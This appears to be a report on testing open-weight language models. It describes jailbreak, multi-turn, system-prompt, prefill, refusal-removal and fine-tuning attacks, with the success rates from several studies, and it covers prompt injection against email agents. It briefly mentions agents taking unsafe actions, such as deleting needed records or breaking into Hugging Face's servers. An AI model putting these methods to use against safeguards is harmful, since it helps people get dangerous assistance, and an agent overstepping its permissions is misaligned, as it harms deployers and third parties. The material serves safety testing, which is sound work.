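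A buyer choosing a chatbot for a school can use the original scores, and Llama's 97 is a good result for that purpose. The modified scores matter more for a release decision, but they are all likely to be close to zero, so they can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one. That difference depends on whether the answers are correct and specific enough to use, but the benchmark only measures whether a model provides what the user asked for. It counts a small 2024 model's eighteen-point list of generic advice as a failure, and would count a frontier model's working plan the same way.

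How often terrorists use these models is also somewhat uncertain. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI helped with terrorism, extremism or mass violence. Yet CBS News writes that the October report found no evidence of use by terrorists or extremist groups apart from one extremist chatbot. Both can be true only if the second statement is limited to the models in the report or their modified copies. If so, the case for ranking terrorism high for open-weight models rests mainly on what those models would answer rather than on what attackers have done with them.

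Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts many of the modified models, welcomed the benchmark as one signal among many but objected to equating "abliterated" with "harmful". His company has an interest in that view, but he is right that a model that refuses less can be useful, as Hugging Face found when it investigated the break-in on its own servers.

### Weaknesses that hurt the deployer

Prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe actions by agents belong on a separate list because they usually harm the organisation running the model or its customers.

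Suppose a company runs an open-weight model as an email assistant that can search customer records and send messages. An attacker could cause data leakage by sending an email with a prompt injection that gets the model to look up a customer's file and forward it to them. The attacker wouldn't have to touch the weights or get the model to write anything that a harm filter would block.

Someone who runs the model to write ransomware doesn't have to worry about prompt injection, since they write the system prompt and choose what the model reads. If they use an agent for hacking, its weakness to prompt injection might even help the defender, who could derail it by planting instructions on the target's machines.

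An agent can take unsafe actions even when no one is attacking it. An agent with permission to clean up a database might delete records that the company needs. The damage can also reach third parties, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

These weaknesses differ from misuse on the four criteria. Severity depends on what the deployer connects to the model. An assistant that can only draft replies can do less harm than one that can send payments. The deployer can also fix much of the problem after release, for example by withdrawing a permission, requiring a person to approve payments, or switching to another model. Changes to the weights help too, because the deployer has no reason to undo them. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that training methods have improved and success rates for prompt injection have fallen.

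Both the developer and the deployer need to test. The developer can measure how readily the bare model follows instructions hidden in documents and publish the result with the weights. Only the deployer can test the finished system, with its own data, tools and permissions. For an agent model intended for businesses, this testing should start alongside the misuse tests, since many ordinary customers will depend on the model from the first day.

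### What hazard taxonomies leave out

A hazard taxonomy lists the harms that a test programme recognises, and testers tend to overlook whatever isn't on the list. According to Tech Against Terrorism, governments' security reviews of new models mainly target cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear risks, with terrorism as a secondary concern. GNET (2026), a research network on extremism and technology, similarly complains that terrorism and violent extremism are not among the specific AI risks governed by the European Union's AI Office, which can fine model providers.

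Tech Against Terrorism's own taxonomy fills that gap by listing about 150 ways to misuse AI for terrorism. By design, it omits most of the other harms in the ranking above, such as self-harm, ordinary fraud and abuse imagery with no terrorist purpose. The pilot tested only 26 of its entries, about 17%. A long taxonomy can therefore make coverage look broader than it is unless the testers state which entries they used.

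Ubicloud's study scored models in five areas, including prompt injection and the protection of secrets, which are outside the terrorism taxonomy's scope. But its areas don't separate harms by severity, so help with a nerve agent and help with an insulting message both fall under refusal and jailbreaks. It also has no area for unsafe actions by agents. A developer who combined the two lists would still have to add self-harm and abuse imagery.

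### Testing common harms as well

The argument for concentrating on catastrophic harms is that a release can't be undone and a single attack could kill thousands. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that developers and government institutes now treat a major cyber, biological or chemical terror event involving AI as a credible concern. Testing for insults or petty fraud takes expert time away from catastrophic harms, and a bad result on petty fraud would rarely stop a release.

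Ranking harms by severity per incident leaves out how often incidents happen. In an invented example, a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an attack that kills 10,000 people, which is one expected death a year. A million people also confide in copies of the model, and its replies lead to the death of 1 in 100,000 of them each year, which is ten deaths a year. Nobody knows the real numbers. There are good reasons to give extra weight to disasters from which a society might not recover, but a ranking that ignores frequency could still miss most of the harm a model does.

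Built-in safeguards also seem weakest against common harms. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models in 2025. Jewish Insider's *ADL study finds leading AI models generate extremist content after antisemitic prompts* (2025) reports that a prompt about untraceable guns and silencers produced dangerous content 68% of the time, and that none of the models refused a prompt based on an old slur about Jews and finance. In 44% of cases the models listed synagogues in an American city along with the nearest gun shops. Any map service provides the same addresses, so the added help is small, but a model that readily complies has failed to detect the request's possible purpose. Tech Against Terrorism found a similar weakness in its second edition, where models that correctly refused to discuss mass attacks failed on radicalisation.

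Testing for these harms needn't take much from the budget for the severe ones. Hadley puts the cost of his benchmark at $500 but doesn't break that figure down. A developer can run such automated tests across every category, on both the original model and a copy without refusals, and reserve its biologists and security specialists for the top-ranked categories. If the modified copy gives correct, specific answers in a category that scored low, the score for added help was wrong, and a specialist should review that category before release.

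## Attacks through prompts and response prefilling

An attacker can often get past a model's refusals by changing the text it receives rather than its weights. These attacks require no training, and an attacker using a hosted API doesn't need hardware that can run the model. They range in difficulty from sending one chat message to controlling the first words of the model's response.

### Single requests

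Testers usually begin by asking for something harmful in plain words and counting how often the model refuses. In some areas, a plain request is all an attacker needs. NIST's summary of the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 reports that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, which are working attacks on software vulnerabilities.

If the model refuses a request, the attacker can put it in another form. Developers train refusals on a limited set of examples, but the model learned language from far more text. It may therefore understand a request in a rare language, in a simple code or inside a story, even though few of its refusal examples took that form. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) points out that safety training is particularly weak in languages with little text to train on. A test only in English misses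 this weakness.

Rewording prompts by hand takes time, but another model can do it. In a method called PAIR, one model writes a jailbreak, reads the target's answer and writes an improved version. A later method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, develops several versions at once and drops the least promising. Both methods require only exchanging messages with the target.

Dheekonda and colleagues at Dreadnode, a security company, present a tool that automates most of the remaining work. The tester describes a goal in ordinary language, and an AI agent chooses from more than 45 attacks and 450 ways of transforming a prompt, runs the attacks and scores the answers. Dreadnode claims that the tool cuts this work from weeks to hours, which would help attackers as much as testers. Against Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta, the tool achieved an attack success rate of about 85% without anyone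 writing code. That rate isn't comparable with results from tests that send each prompt once, because it relies on Tree of Attacks, which makes many attempts at each goal. The most severe result came from a prompt that gave the model the invented role of a safety researcher.

Public weights also let an attacker calculate how each change to a string of characters in the prompt affects the probability of a compliant answer, and keep the changes that raise it. Dheekonda and colleagues recount a 2023 study in which strings found this way also worked on other families of models, so an attacker can use an open-weight model to prepare an attack on a closed one. Against the open-weight model itself, the calculation is usually not worth the effort because easier attacks work.

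### Multi-turn conversations

In a multi-turn attack, the attacker spreads the request over several messages. One common method, Crescendo, starts with harmless questions about a subject and asks for a little more each time, so that no message looks much worse than the one before. The model's earlier answers become part of its context, and after several helpful answers it is more likely to give another than to refuse. According to Computer Weekly's *AI jailbreaking techniques prove highly effective against DeepSeek*, a skilled attacker can get the model to fulfill the request within five exchanges.

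Hosted models with provider safeguards have also failed against such attacks. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that two research groups got instructions for an incendiary weapon from GPT-5, in three and four messages, within a day of its release in August 2025. OpenAI had reported about 5,000 hours of red teaming. The month before, one of the groups, NeuralTrust, had attacked xAI's Grok-4. The group's first prompts were too direct and triggered the safeguards, but subtler ones worked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Grok-4 Jailbroken Two Days After Release Using Combined Attack* gives success rates of 67% for the incendiary weapon, 50% for methamphetamine and 30% for toxins. A filter that checks one message at a time is unlikely to catch an attack in which no single message is openly harmful.

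The broadest comparison of open-weight models comes from the network company Cisco. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts*, Chang, Conley and colleagues (2025) tested eight models from eight developers. For the single-turn test, they sent each model 1,024 attack prompts from a private database, with no follow-up. For the multi-turn test, GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model then more than two years old, generated the attacks. It used five strategies to pursue 96 harmful goals and adapted its messages to the answers, typically over five to ten turns. GPT-3.5 Turbo also judged whether each of these attacks had succeeded.

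| Model | Developer | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large-2 | Mistral | 21.97% | 92.78% | 4.2 times |
| Llama 3.3-70B-Instruct | Meta | 16.70% | 87.02% | 5.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | Alibaba | 12.70% | 86.18% | 6.8 times |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | DeepSeek | 18.07% | 79.65% | 4.4 times |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 6.35% | 54.20% | 8.5 times |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | 7.42% | 48.36% | 6.5 times |
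| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | 6.35% | 39.66% | 6.2 times |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | Google | 15.33% | 25.86% | 1.7 times |

The average attack success rate rose from 13.11% with single prompts to 64.21% in conversations. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b did equally well on single prompts, but their rates differed by 15 points in conversations. Qwen did slightly better than Gemma on single prompts but failed more than three times as often in conversations.

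Part of the increase may come from the number of messages, since a conversation gives the attacker more chances than a single prompt does. A model that fails on 13.11% of single prompts would fail at least once in five independent tries with a probability of 1 − 0.8689⁵, or about 50%, and at least once in ten with a probability of about 75%. The multi-turn average lies between these figures. Extra tries probably explain less of the increase than this calculation suggests, because real tries at the same request aren't independent and the early messages in a conversation are often harmless. To measure their effect, Cisco would have to send each model as many separate prompts per goal as there are messages in a conversation. Chang and colleagues list repeated prompts as a subject for further research. Whatever the cause of the increase, a test limited to one message per goal greatly underestimates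 what an attacker can get in ten minutes.

Chang and colleagues attribute the differences between models mainly to the developers' goals for them. Meta largely leaves adding safety measures to the companies that build on Llama. Mistral states that its model has no moderation mechanisms, and the technical reports from Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek don't address safety or security. Google and OpenAI describe more safety work, and their models have the two lowest multi-turn attack success rates.

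This explanation is plausible, but Google's result only weakly supports it. Gemma-3-1B is by far the smallest of the eight models, with one billion parameters. It may have failed to follow some conversations or produced nothing that the judge rated as harmful, which isn't the same as refusing. Four of the other models did better than Gemma on single prompts. A larger Gemma model would have been a fairer test of Google's approach.

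Success depended more on the model than on the strategy. The five strategies succeeded in 89% to 95% of conversations with Mistral Large-2 and in 20% to 33% with Gemma. Recasting a request after a refusal worked best against Phi-4, gpt-oss-20b and Gemma, but worst against Mistral, Llama and Qwen. Testers who have time for only one strategy therefore can't choose it based on results from another developer's model.

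Cisco's figures are approximate. A more capable attacker than GPT-3.5 Turbo would probably have succeeded more often, and a better judge might have raised or lowered the rates. Chang and colleagues also count it as a failure when a model reveals its system prompt, which isn't misuse by the person running it. They report a total of 499 conversations "across all models", but this is probably the number per model, since 96 goals with five strategies make 480 conversations for one model. If 499 is the total, each model had only about 62 conversations, too few to separate models with similar rates. Cisco also sells the kind of protection that the paper recommends.

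### Reused public jailbreaks

Once someone has done the work of finding a jailbreak, others can copy it with almost no effort. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, showed this with DeepSeek-V4-Pro in May 2026. The model refused every direct request from Struppek and colleagues for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism, but the three attacks described earlier succeeded on 98% to 100% of requests in every domain.

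| Attack on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | What the attacker controls | Attacker's time | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak for DeepSeek-V3.2 | User prompt | 15 minutes | 100% |
| Invented user with special authority | User prompt and system prompt | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Prefilled safety assessment | User prompt, system prompt and start of the response | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The first attack is the old jailbreak from social media. New versions of a model often inherit training data and methods from their predecessors, so if nobody adds a known jailbreak to the refusal training, there is little reason to expect the new version to resist it. DeepSeek may not have looked for such problems. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in V3.2's documentation, though it notes that the company may have run some without publishing them.

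Many jailbreaks need adapting before they work on a new model. But checking the existing ones takes minutes, so a developer should run every public jailbreak for its earlier models on a new model before releasing the weights. Failures found at this stage are also the easiest to fix, because the developer already has the exact text to train against.

FAR.AI has also estimated the cost of finding a reusable jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The testers broke known jailbreaks into building blocks, recombined them automatically and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four hosted models. For Grok 4.5, finding an attack that worked in every domain cost $58, and finding one for cyber alone cost $24. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the search cost less than $300. The estimates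 assume an attacker with little skill who uses FAR.AI's own toolkit, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. Only the first attacker has to pay for the search, because once someone posts a jailbreak, others pay only for their own queries.

### System-prompt manipulation

Developers train chat models to give the system prompt more weight than the user's messages, so that a company can set rules its customers can't override. An attacker who writes the system prompt gives their own instructions that extra weight. In FAR.AI's second attack, the prompts described a user with special authorisation, and the model, which had no way to check the claim, answered as if it were true.

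Tests of GPT-5 show how much a system prompt can change a model's behaviour. The security firm SPLX ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios on the model with and without basic safety instructions. SC Media reports that the instructions raised the model's safety score from 13.6% to 57.1% and its security score from 2.4% to 43.4%. Only the lower scores are relevant to misuse of an open model, since an attacker would leave the instructions out.

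The FAR.AI team ran all its attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro through the official API, so the results show what a paying customer could do without downloading anything. The attacks would probably work about as well on a private copy, since any filters on DeepSeek's service failed to stop them. All direct requests were refused, but it is less certain that a private copy would refuse them all, because a provider's filter could have blocked some before they reached the model.

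The success rates also don't show whether control of the system prompt makes an attack stronger, because the attack that needed only the user prompt already reached 100%. That control might make a large difference on a model with better defences.

### How prefilling works

A language model writes its response one token at a time. If x stands for the whole conversation so far and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ for the tokens of the response already written, the model calculates a probability for every possible next token:

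P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

It picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first k tokens, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ, and the model takes over from there. Its first token of its own is yₖ₊₁, which it draws from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ)

The model's next-token calculation does not mark which tokens the model generated and which a person typed in. If the response already begins as a helpful answer, the model continues it.

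Prefilling works so well because refusal training mostly changes the beginning of a response. If a hypothetical model has a 1% chance of starting to comply with a harmful request, and a 90% chance of finishing the answer once it has started, a direct request has a 0.9% chance (0.01 × 0.9) of getting a full harmful answer. An attacker who writes the compliant opening raises that chance to 90%. Refusal training that lowered only the 1% figure, to 0.1%, would make the model look ten times safer on direct requests, but prefilling would still work 90% of the time.

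Prefilling takes a few lines of code on a private machine, but for the largest models, getting the hardware is the bigger obstacle. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in a 4-bit version. Attackers don't need their own hardware if they can use a host that accepts prefilling.

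### Twenty-three strategies on fifty models

Earlier researchers had mostly tried a few prefills on a few models. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 strategies on 50 models from six developers. They used 179 clearly harmful requests, mainly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each request, they prepared five versions of every strategy. A publicly available model that doesn't refuse requests wrote most of these, so the attacker didn't have to compose them. Two other models rated the responses with the prefill removed, and an attack counted as successful only if both rated the response seriously helpful for causing harm.

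Unlike Cisco's study, this one also included a control, in which the testers sent each request 115 times without a prefill to match the number of prefilled attempts (23 strategies with five versions each). Repetition alone elicited harmful answers from some models. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Kimi-K2-Thinking and the two Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently.

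Among six large recent models, the best single strategy succeeded on 74% of requests for GLM-4.7 and on more than 90% for Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-120b and the Instruct version of Qwen3-Next. It succeeded on only about 32% for the Thinking version of Qwen3-Next, which reasons before it answers. The share of requests for which at least one of the 23 strategies works approaches 100% for nearly all models and reaches 75% for Qwen3-Next Thinking. A tester who used only the best strategy on that model would have missed more than half of the requests that an attacker could get through.

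Choosing a weak strategy would have been much more misleading. A generic friendly opening, which a tester might think of first, worked on only 19.6% of requests on average across the six models. Naming the subject of the request in the opening raised this to 47.1%. Imitating an internal system message worked best, averaging 73.7%, and inventing scholarly references averaged 67.5%. Strategies that garbled the text, for example by reversing it, did badly.

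Struppek and colleagues found that larger and smaller models were similarly vulnerable within the Llama 3, Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss families. In the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family, larger models were easier to attack. The researchers suggest that training data and safety training matter more than the number of parameters. Developers therefore can't assume that the largest model in a family will resist attacks better than the smaller ones they have already tested.

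The requests were mostly general questions that required little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the answers were correct. The study shows that prefilling gets these models to try to help, but experts in the subject would need to test the quality of that help separately.

### Why some reasoning models hold out longer

A reasoning model has an extra stage in which it can recognise a harmful request, and an attacker can prefill either the reasoning or the final answer. When Struppek and colleagues prefilled the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, the models often wrote well-organised harmful instructions there and then refused in the final answer. The testers rightly counted these responses as successful attacks.

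The gpt-oss models resisted prefilling better at first. With prefilled reasoning, all strategies combined succeeded on only 25% of requests for gpt-oss-120b. When the testers made the model skip its reasoning and prefilled its answer instead, the rate rose to at least 99%. Running only the first test would have understated the success rate by a factor of about four.

Skipping the reasoning also made the model less capable. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scores 96.2%, and most prefills lowered that by 10 to 54 percentage points. This loss may not matter to an attacker who wants facts, but it would matter to one who needs the model to solve a hard technical problem. The testers therefore wrote a prefill that imitates the safety check the model usually does at the start of its reasoning and concludes that the request is safe. This worked on 92.2% of requests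 and lowered the MATH-500 score by only 4.8 points. The harmful answers were also longer, averaging 2,912 tokens compared with 1,754 for the general strategies.

A similar prefill for Qwen3-Next Thinking raised the success rate of a single strategy from about 32% to 54.8%, and to 83.8% when the testers also ended the reasoning early. They report doing little prompt engineering for the gpt-oss version. They needed to see how the model normally reasons about borderline requests, which anyone with the weights can do.

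Prefilling succeeded about as often as removing a model's refusals, but which attack produced better answers depended on the model. In a preliminary comparison judged by GPT-5.2, the prefilled gpt-oss-120b gave a better answer than the copy without refusals in 86.9% of cases. For the two Qwen3-Next models, the copy without refusals gave the better answer in 85.8% and 92.2% of cases. Testers who want to know the worst a model can do therefore need to try both kinds of attack.

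### Kimi K3.1 Pro

FAR.AI's newest test found the same pattern on the strongest open-weight model. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* reports that a single short text, used every time, raised compliance from 0.3% to as much as 99.4%. A fixed text can therefore be enough, without a new opening for each question, even though prefills that named the subject of the request did better than generic ones in the earlier study. This makes the attack as easy to share as the DeepSeek jailbreak, at least among people who can control the start of the response. The 99.4% is the highest figure in the test, so the average may be somewhat lower, but the increase from 0.3% is too large for this to matter much.

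### Defences that developers have tried

Better refusal training has helped somewhat. Researchers have fine-tuned models to resist prefills, and Struppek and colleagues see progress in gpt-oss and Qwen3-Next Thinking compared with older models. The aim is for a model to be able to stop and refuse after it has begun to comply, but none of the 50 models does this reliably yet. Other researchers have put examples of good behaviour into the prompt as a defence, but an attacker who writes the prompt can leave them out.

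OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a different method, called safe completion, which teaches the model to give a helpful answer within safe limits instead of choosing between full compliance and refusal. OpenAI reported better results than with its older, refusal-trained o3 model, yet at least three groups claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release. A new defence often does well against the attacks that existed when its designers tested it. Chang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Milad Nasr and others that examined 12 defences. Fixed, single-turn attacks often had success rates near zero, but attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

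Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* reports that Fangcun AI, a safety company, found DeepSeek's version 4.1 substantially safer than earlier models and close to leading closed models in several areas. However, an attacker can keep using V4-Pro.

The defences with the best record combine several layers. In FAR.AI's price comparison, the testers found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate that finding one with their toolkit would cost more than $14,000. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes this resistance to more than a year of investment in layered defences, which can include refusal training, filters on inputs and outputs, and monitors that read the model's reasoning. Of these, only refusal training comes with downloaded weights.

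Before Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to hacking from the training data while keeping general programming skills. A prompt can't undo this the way it can undo a refusal, because even if a prefill gets the model to comply, the model can offer only what it has learned. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The reduction is modest, nobody outside the company has verified it, and the model still outperformed its predecessor.

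### What a direct-request refusal rate predicts

After Mindgard jailbroke two Kimi models, Moonshot replied that its model had generally shown a high refusal rate for such requests in internal tests, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cercetătorii au convins un IA chinez să le explice cum se fabrică*, which cites the BBC. That may well be true and doesn't contradict Mindgard's result, since Kimi K3.1 Pro also refuses almost all harmful requests when someone asks directly. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that Mindgard didn't establish whether the harmful answers would work in practice.

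A model's refusal rate on direct requests is useful for predicting how it responds to people who don't try to bypass its refusals, including curious teenagers and people in crisis, but it predicts little about how the model responds to attackers. In FAR.AI's study, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next Thinking were both among the most consistent refusers without prefills, but the best general prefill strategy succeeded on over 90% of requests to one and about 32% to the other.

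Testers should treat direct requests as a baseline and order the other attacks by the access and effort they require. Public jailbreaks for the developer's earlier models come first because they take minutes to try. Automated multi-turn attacks come next. Testers should use several multi-turn strategies and compare the results with those from single prompts given the same number of tries. Then they can replace the system prompt, and finally prefill the response. For a reasoning model, they need to prefill the reasoning and the answer separately, try at least one prefill that imitates the model's own safety check, and grade everything the model writes.

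If an early attack succeeds on nearly every request in a domain, trying more jailbreaks there adds little. The team can spend the remaining time having specialists judge whether the answers are correct and useful. If the general attacks fail, the team should spend more time on attacks tailored to the model before calling it resistant, since tailored attacks raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next Thinking from about 32% to 83.8%.

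## Attacks that alter the model

Tampering changes a model's weights or the activations it computes while running. Changes to the weights last, so once someone has saved an altered copy, anyone who runs it can ask for harmful help in plain words. A jailbreak, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged and has to accompany every harmful request.

### Refusal removal

Refusal largely depends on a single direction in a model's activations. Refusal removal, or abliteration, edits the weights so that the model can no longer use that direction. The edit requires no further training and teaches the model nothing new. Afterward, the model handles harmful requests, such as requests for malware, much as it handles harmless ones.

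Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, compared how a small Llama model represented harmful and harmless requests after such an edit. The requests that got harmful answers had moved towards the harmless ones, and the model refused every request that stayed clearly apart. But it also refused several that had moved, so the direction doesn't fully explain refusal.

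Financial Times journalists removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to the newspaper's report of 25 May 2026, reprinted in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool they used, said he had done the same to Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release.

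Larger models are harder to edit, and the edited model can perform measurably worse than the original. *Guardrails Under Test*, a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, calls editing uncertain at frontier scale for these reasons, though it adds that targeted removal has worked on Kimi K2, a model with about a trillion parameters. On smaller models, the loss in performance can be slight. Llama 3.1 8B scored 68% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, before Kuo and colleagues removed its refusals, and 67% afterwards.

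### How common modified models are

NPR counted over 6,000 abliterated models on Hugging Face in a report of 31 May 2026, carried by WXXI News, compared with about 600 in 2024. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with his tool since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own claims. The two model counts probably overlap, so they can't be added together. They may also include many versions of the same original, since a popular model can appear in several sizes and file formats.

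Thirteen million downloads of 3,500 models is an average of about 3,700 per model, but downloads don't measure how many people use a model. The count can overstate use because one person or automated system can download the same file many times, and some people never run what they download. It can also understate reach because people pass copies on, and a hosting company can serve thousands of customers from a single download.

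The counts also don't show what people ask these models. The models run on private machines, so the evidence of their use is anecdotal and doesn't give a rate of misuse. NPR mentions a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI, and a user of a cybercrime forum who recommended Weidmann's tool to someone planning scam calls. It also mentions legitimate uses, such as security research and police simulations of attacks. Availability matters more than use when deciding what to test, though, and a developer can make its own stripped copy before release to see how it behaves.

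### Fine-tuning attacks

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. In harmful fine-tuning, the examples show the model answering requests it would otherwise refuse. FAR.AI's page on its researcher *Kellin Pelrine* describes a 2023 test in which as few as 15 harmful examples removed core safeguards from GPT-4, a closed model that OpenAI let customers fine-tune on its servers.

Attackers can save money by using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. According to *Guardrails Under Test*, LoRA cut the refusal rate of an open model with 70 billion parameters to roughly 1%, on a single graphics card and for less than $200.

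Jailbreak-tuning trains a model to comply whenever a request includes a particular jailbreak prompt. FAR.AI reports that models altered this way give detailed answers to arbitrary harmful requests. It concludes that releasing any fine-tunable model also releases its "evil twin", an equally capable model that will help with anything.

Fine-tuning costs more than removing refusals and needs training data, but it can also add knowledge and skills. For that reason, before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it as an attacker would.

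### Accidental loss of refusals

A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records can weaken the model's refusals without meaning to. The records contain thousands of helpful answers and probably no harmful requests, so the training reinforces helpfulness but not refusal. In the GPT-4 test, fine-tuning on 100 benign examples was enough to remove core safeguards.

The people at risk here are the company's own users, who haven't tried to get around the model's refusals. Before release, a developer can fine-tune a copy of the model on a few ordinary datasets and publish how much the refusal rate falls. But the developer can't anticipate every customer's data, so a company that fine-tunes a model has to repeat the refusal tests on its own version.

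### Merging, pruning and quantization

Many people modify models only to make them cheaper to run or better at some task, but their changes can still affect safety. Merging combines the weights of several models, for example by averaging them, and the result may comply with harmful requests if one of the originals did. Pruning deletes weights that seem to contribute little to ordinary tasks, but those weights may still matter for refusal. Quantization rounds every weight, which can change a model's answer to a request it only narrowly refused. Distillation trains a new model on an existing model's outputs, and if those outputs include few refusals, the new model has few examples of refusal to learn from.

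These mechanisms are plausible, but it isn't clear how large their effects are in current models. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has tested these changes adversarially on models with tamper-resistant training, and most research on tamper resistance concerns fine-tuning. Testing should start with quantized copies, since they are common and testing them requires no training. Testers only have to give the same harmful requests to the original model and its most popular compressed versions.

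### How to build a tamper test

In a tamper test, testers alter a copy of the model and then measure how harmful and how capable the copy is. They have to choose the attacks, the budget, and how to measure harm and capability.

Red teams should include at least one attack that edits the model without training it and at least one that trains it, because a defence often works only against the kind of attack its designers anticipated.

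The budget should cover many attempts at each attack. A fine-tuning attack has many settings, and a poor choice can leave the refusals intact or ruin the model. If one combination of settings in ten works, a tester who tries a single combination will find the model resistant 90% of the time. With 40 combinations and independent results, the chance that all fail is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. Reports should give the number of attempts as well as the length of training, which researchers measure in steps, tokens or computing power.

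Evaluators have to measure how useful the model's answers are to an attacker as well as whether it refuses, since a vague or garbled answer is of little use. They also have to check the model's general ability, because training that removes refusals can damage the model so badly that it agrees to everything but can do almost nothing.

Testers can also measure the model at intervals during the attack. Two models may end up equally harmful, one after ten training steps and the other after 5,000, and a test run only at the end would rate them the same. *TamperTest*, a testing framework, therefore tracks safety throughout fine-tuning and condenses the results into one number, the tamper resistance integral.

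### TamperBench

On 25 August 2026, the University of Waterloo announced in *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* that researchers had defeated the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. The announcement was based on the paper *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from a project that Waterloo led with FAR.AI.

The researchers ran nine attacks on each model and tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack. They scored harm with StrongREJECT, which grades each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. They measured ability with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They took the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its original MMLU-Pro score, so a model that began at 45% had to stay at or above 40.5%.

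For every model, at least one attack produced a harmfulness score above 0.74. Ordinary models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. The six malicious attacks that change the weights had similar average scores:

| Attack | What the training teaches the model | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning | To comply when the prompt sets helpfulness against refusal | 0.84 |
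| Harmful fine-tuning of all weights | To answer harmful requests | 0.82 |
| Harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | The same, through a small set of additional weights | 0.81 |
| Backdoor jailbreak-tuning | To comply when a trigger appears in the prompt | 0.79 |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | To answer harmful requests in several languages | 0.76 |
| Style-modulation jailbreak-tuning | To comply when the prompt asks for a certain style | 0.76 |

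An attack on a model's internal representations had milder effects on the models with seven or eight billion parameters. The other two attacks were benign fine-tuning, with and without LoRA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after these, compared with 0.85 after the malicious attacks. But the researchers also chose the most harmful settings for benign fine-tuning, which no company adapting a model would do, so 0.35 is closer to the worst likely accident than to a typical one.

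The limit on lost ability mattered. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning would have counted as a great success for the attacker, even though its MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59% to 18%. The limit is somewhat loose in practice. With 560 questions, a score of 45% has a standard error of about two points, and the permitted drop is only 4.5 points. Using the same questions before and after reduces this noise but doesn't remove it, so some of the chosen models may have lost slightly more ability than the rule allows.

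It is still unclear whether ordinary post-training (the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot) makes tampering harder. After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than the raw versions. For the four-billion-parameter model, average harmfulness was 0.76 with post-training and 0.84 without it. In the Llama 3 family, the chat versions were more harmful than the raw ones, apparently because they gave better answers once they complied.

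The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as leading ones, though none had more than eight billion parameters and five were versions of the same Llama model with different defences. The researchers also ran smaller searches on two larger models. The same kind of LoRA attack brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, both higher than their eight-billion-parameter relatives. Size alone is therefore unlikely to protect a model, but the study has no result for any model near the size of Kimi K3.

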